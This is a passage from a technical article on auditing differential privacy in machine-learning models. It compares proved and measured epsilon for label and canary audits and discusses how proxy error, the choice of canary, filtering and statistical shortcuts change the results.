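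The attacker looks for displayed labels that are more probable under the trained model than under the proxy. If M and M′ are these two probabilities, the score is (M − M′)(1 − M′)². For example, if the trained model gives Ana a 50% chance of being positive and the proxy gives her 20%, a displayed "positive" label scores 0.19, which suggests that it is real. A "negative" label scores −0.01, and the attacker will probably abstain. The factor (1 − M′)² favours labels that are unlikely under the proxy, because a simulated label would probably have been different.

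The audit measures epsilon under simulation-based DP, and a valid lower bound on it also applies to the epsilon for a change of label. For each proved epsilon, the table gives the range of average measurements across the training methods, which include randomised response with a prior, PATE and, on CIFAR-10, ALIBI.

| Proved epsilon | Measured on CIFAR-10 | Measured on Criteo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | – | 0.06 |
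| 1 | 0.43 to 0.90 | 0.34 to 0.61 |
| 2 | – | 0.52 to 0.75 |
| 4 | – | 1.04 to 1.28 |
| 8 | – | 1.26 to 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.86 to 2.22 | – |
| No privacy protection | 2.13 to 2.53 | 1.31 to 1.60 |

Training without privacy, in the last row, has no finite epsilon, yet the audit measured at most 2.53. An epsilon of 8 or 10 gave almost the same result as no protection. The audit can distinguish an epsilon of 1 from no protection, but a measurement of 1.5 on Criteo does not show that the true epsilon is near 1.5.

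### When the proxy is wrong

An inaccurate proxy can make a safe model appear to leak labels. Suppose 3% of users click, the features are uninformative, and the proxy predicts a 10% click rate. A "click" label is then more than three times as likely to be simulated as real. If the attacker guesses "simulated" for every click and abstains otherwise, 77% of those guesses are right, even without using the trained model. An auditor who assumed a perfect proxy could report an epsilon of up to 1.2 for a model that revealed nothing.

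Kalemaj and colleagues prove a version of the bound that corrects for this error. It uses τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the proxy and the true distribution assign to the same set of labels. In this example, τ is 0.07. The correction is so severe that, in their simulations, the measured epsilon was close to zero once τ reached 0.01.

They therefore recommend setting τ to zero if the proxy is the best classifier available, reasoning that an attacker couldn't tell its labels from real ones either, and they did this in their own experiments. For Criteo, they trained the proxy on one day's data and the audited model on the next day's, assuming that little had changed in between. The table's figures are lower bounds only if such assumptions hold. Running the same game on new records that neither model has seen would be a useful check, because any leakage measured there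 must come from the proxy or from chance.

The number of guesses also matters. In a test of randomised response on a million synthetic records, the attacker first guessed on 0.1% of the records. For epsilons between 1 and 4, the audit's bound was close to the proved epsilon. At smaller epsilons, the bound implied more leakage than was possible, because chance has a large effect on so few guesses. Guessing on 1% of the records fixed this problem but made the bound looser for epsilons between 1 and 4.

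### Does a low measurement mean safety?

Kalemaj and colleagues give several possible reasons for the gap between proved and measured epsilon. Their attacker sees only the model's predictions and not the gradients, the proofs may overstate the leakage, and audits based on a single training run lose precision at large epsilons.

The choice of attack alone can change an audit's result more than threefold. On a model trained without privacy to classify the sentiment of tweets, Kalemaj and colleagues' label audit measured 2.34, while two attacks that test whether a record was in the training data measured 0.72 and 2.52.

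Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, studied the gap between provable and auditable privacy for whole records. They trained 200 models with a canary and 200 without it, then tested whether the final model's loss on the canary revealed its presence. The proved epsilon, for adding or removing a record, was 10. They also audited a filtered version of DP-SGD that repeatedly drops the records with the largest gradients in each class, and they showed by proof that the filter doesn't change this epsilon.

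| Canary | MNIST | MNIST, filtered | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image altered to mislead the model | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image built from the data's least variable direction | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10 without the filter, the choice of canary changed the measured epsilon from 0.47 to 2.93. An auditor who tried only wrong labels would have missed most of the leakage that the best canary revealed.

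The filter reduced most measurements to zero and lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point in these experiments. But it drops the kind of unusual records that auditors plant, so a low result may show only that the filter removed the canary. Modi and colleagues then designed an attack to exploit the filter. They planted 500 canaries with large gradients and 600 with slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the first group and exposed the second. The measured epsilon rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. These figures apply to a whole group of canaries, so they don't contradict an epsilon of 10 for one record.

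This attacker controls gradients directly and knows the filter's settings, which is unrealistic for someone who can only submit images. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the attack with ordinary inputs. The filter may therefore protect against weaker attackers, but the near-zero measurements did not show how badly it could fail against a stronger one.

An audit of typical records can also miss the people at greatest risk. Modi and colleagues gave a quarter of the handwritten digits in each class an unusual colour and trained a model without the filter. A canary from this minority had a measured epsilon of 1.145, compared with 0.043 for one from the majority. When the minority made up 0.5% of each class, the filter removed all the minority records from training.

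Two statistical shortcuts also affect the result. Many auditors choose the best decision threshold and measure leakage on the same models, which favours thresholds that do well by chance. They also often assume that the trade-off between the attack's two kinds of error has the shape Gaussian noise would produce, which may not hold when training samples records at random or hides its intermediate steps. For a blank image planted in MNIST, with a proved epsilon of 10, both shortcuts together gave a measured epsilon of 3.71. Choosing the threshold on half of the models and measuring on the rest lowered it to 1.58, and dropping the Gaussian assumption as well lowered it to 0.18.

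For DP-SGD, much of the gap between audited leakage and the proved epsilon comes from weak attacks or from attackers who see less than the proof assumes. Modi and colleagues cite earlier audits that came within about 30% of the proved epsilon, including some in which the attacker controlled a record's gradients. The proof is therefore nearly tight for such an attacker. Someone who sees only the final model may actually learn less. Theorists have proved this in some settings, but a failed attack can't establish it for a particular model.

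A developer can make a low leakage measurement more informative by running the same audit on a copy of the model trained without the privacy noise. If the audit finds little leakage there too, it is too weak to show that the noise helped. The audit should also give the attacker everything a real attacker would see. For the advertising company in split learning, this includes the gradients it sends to the platform as well as the finished model.
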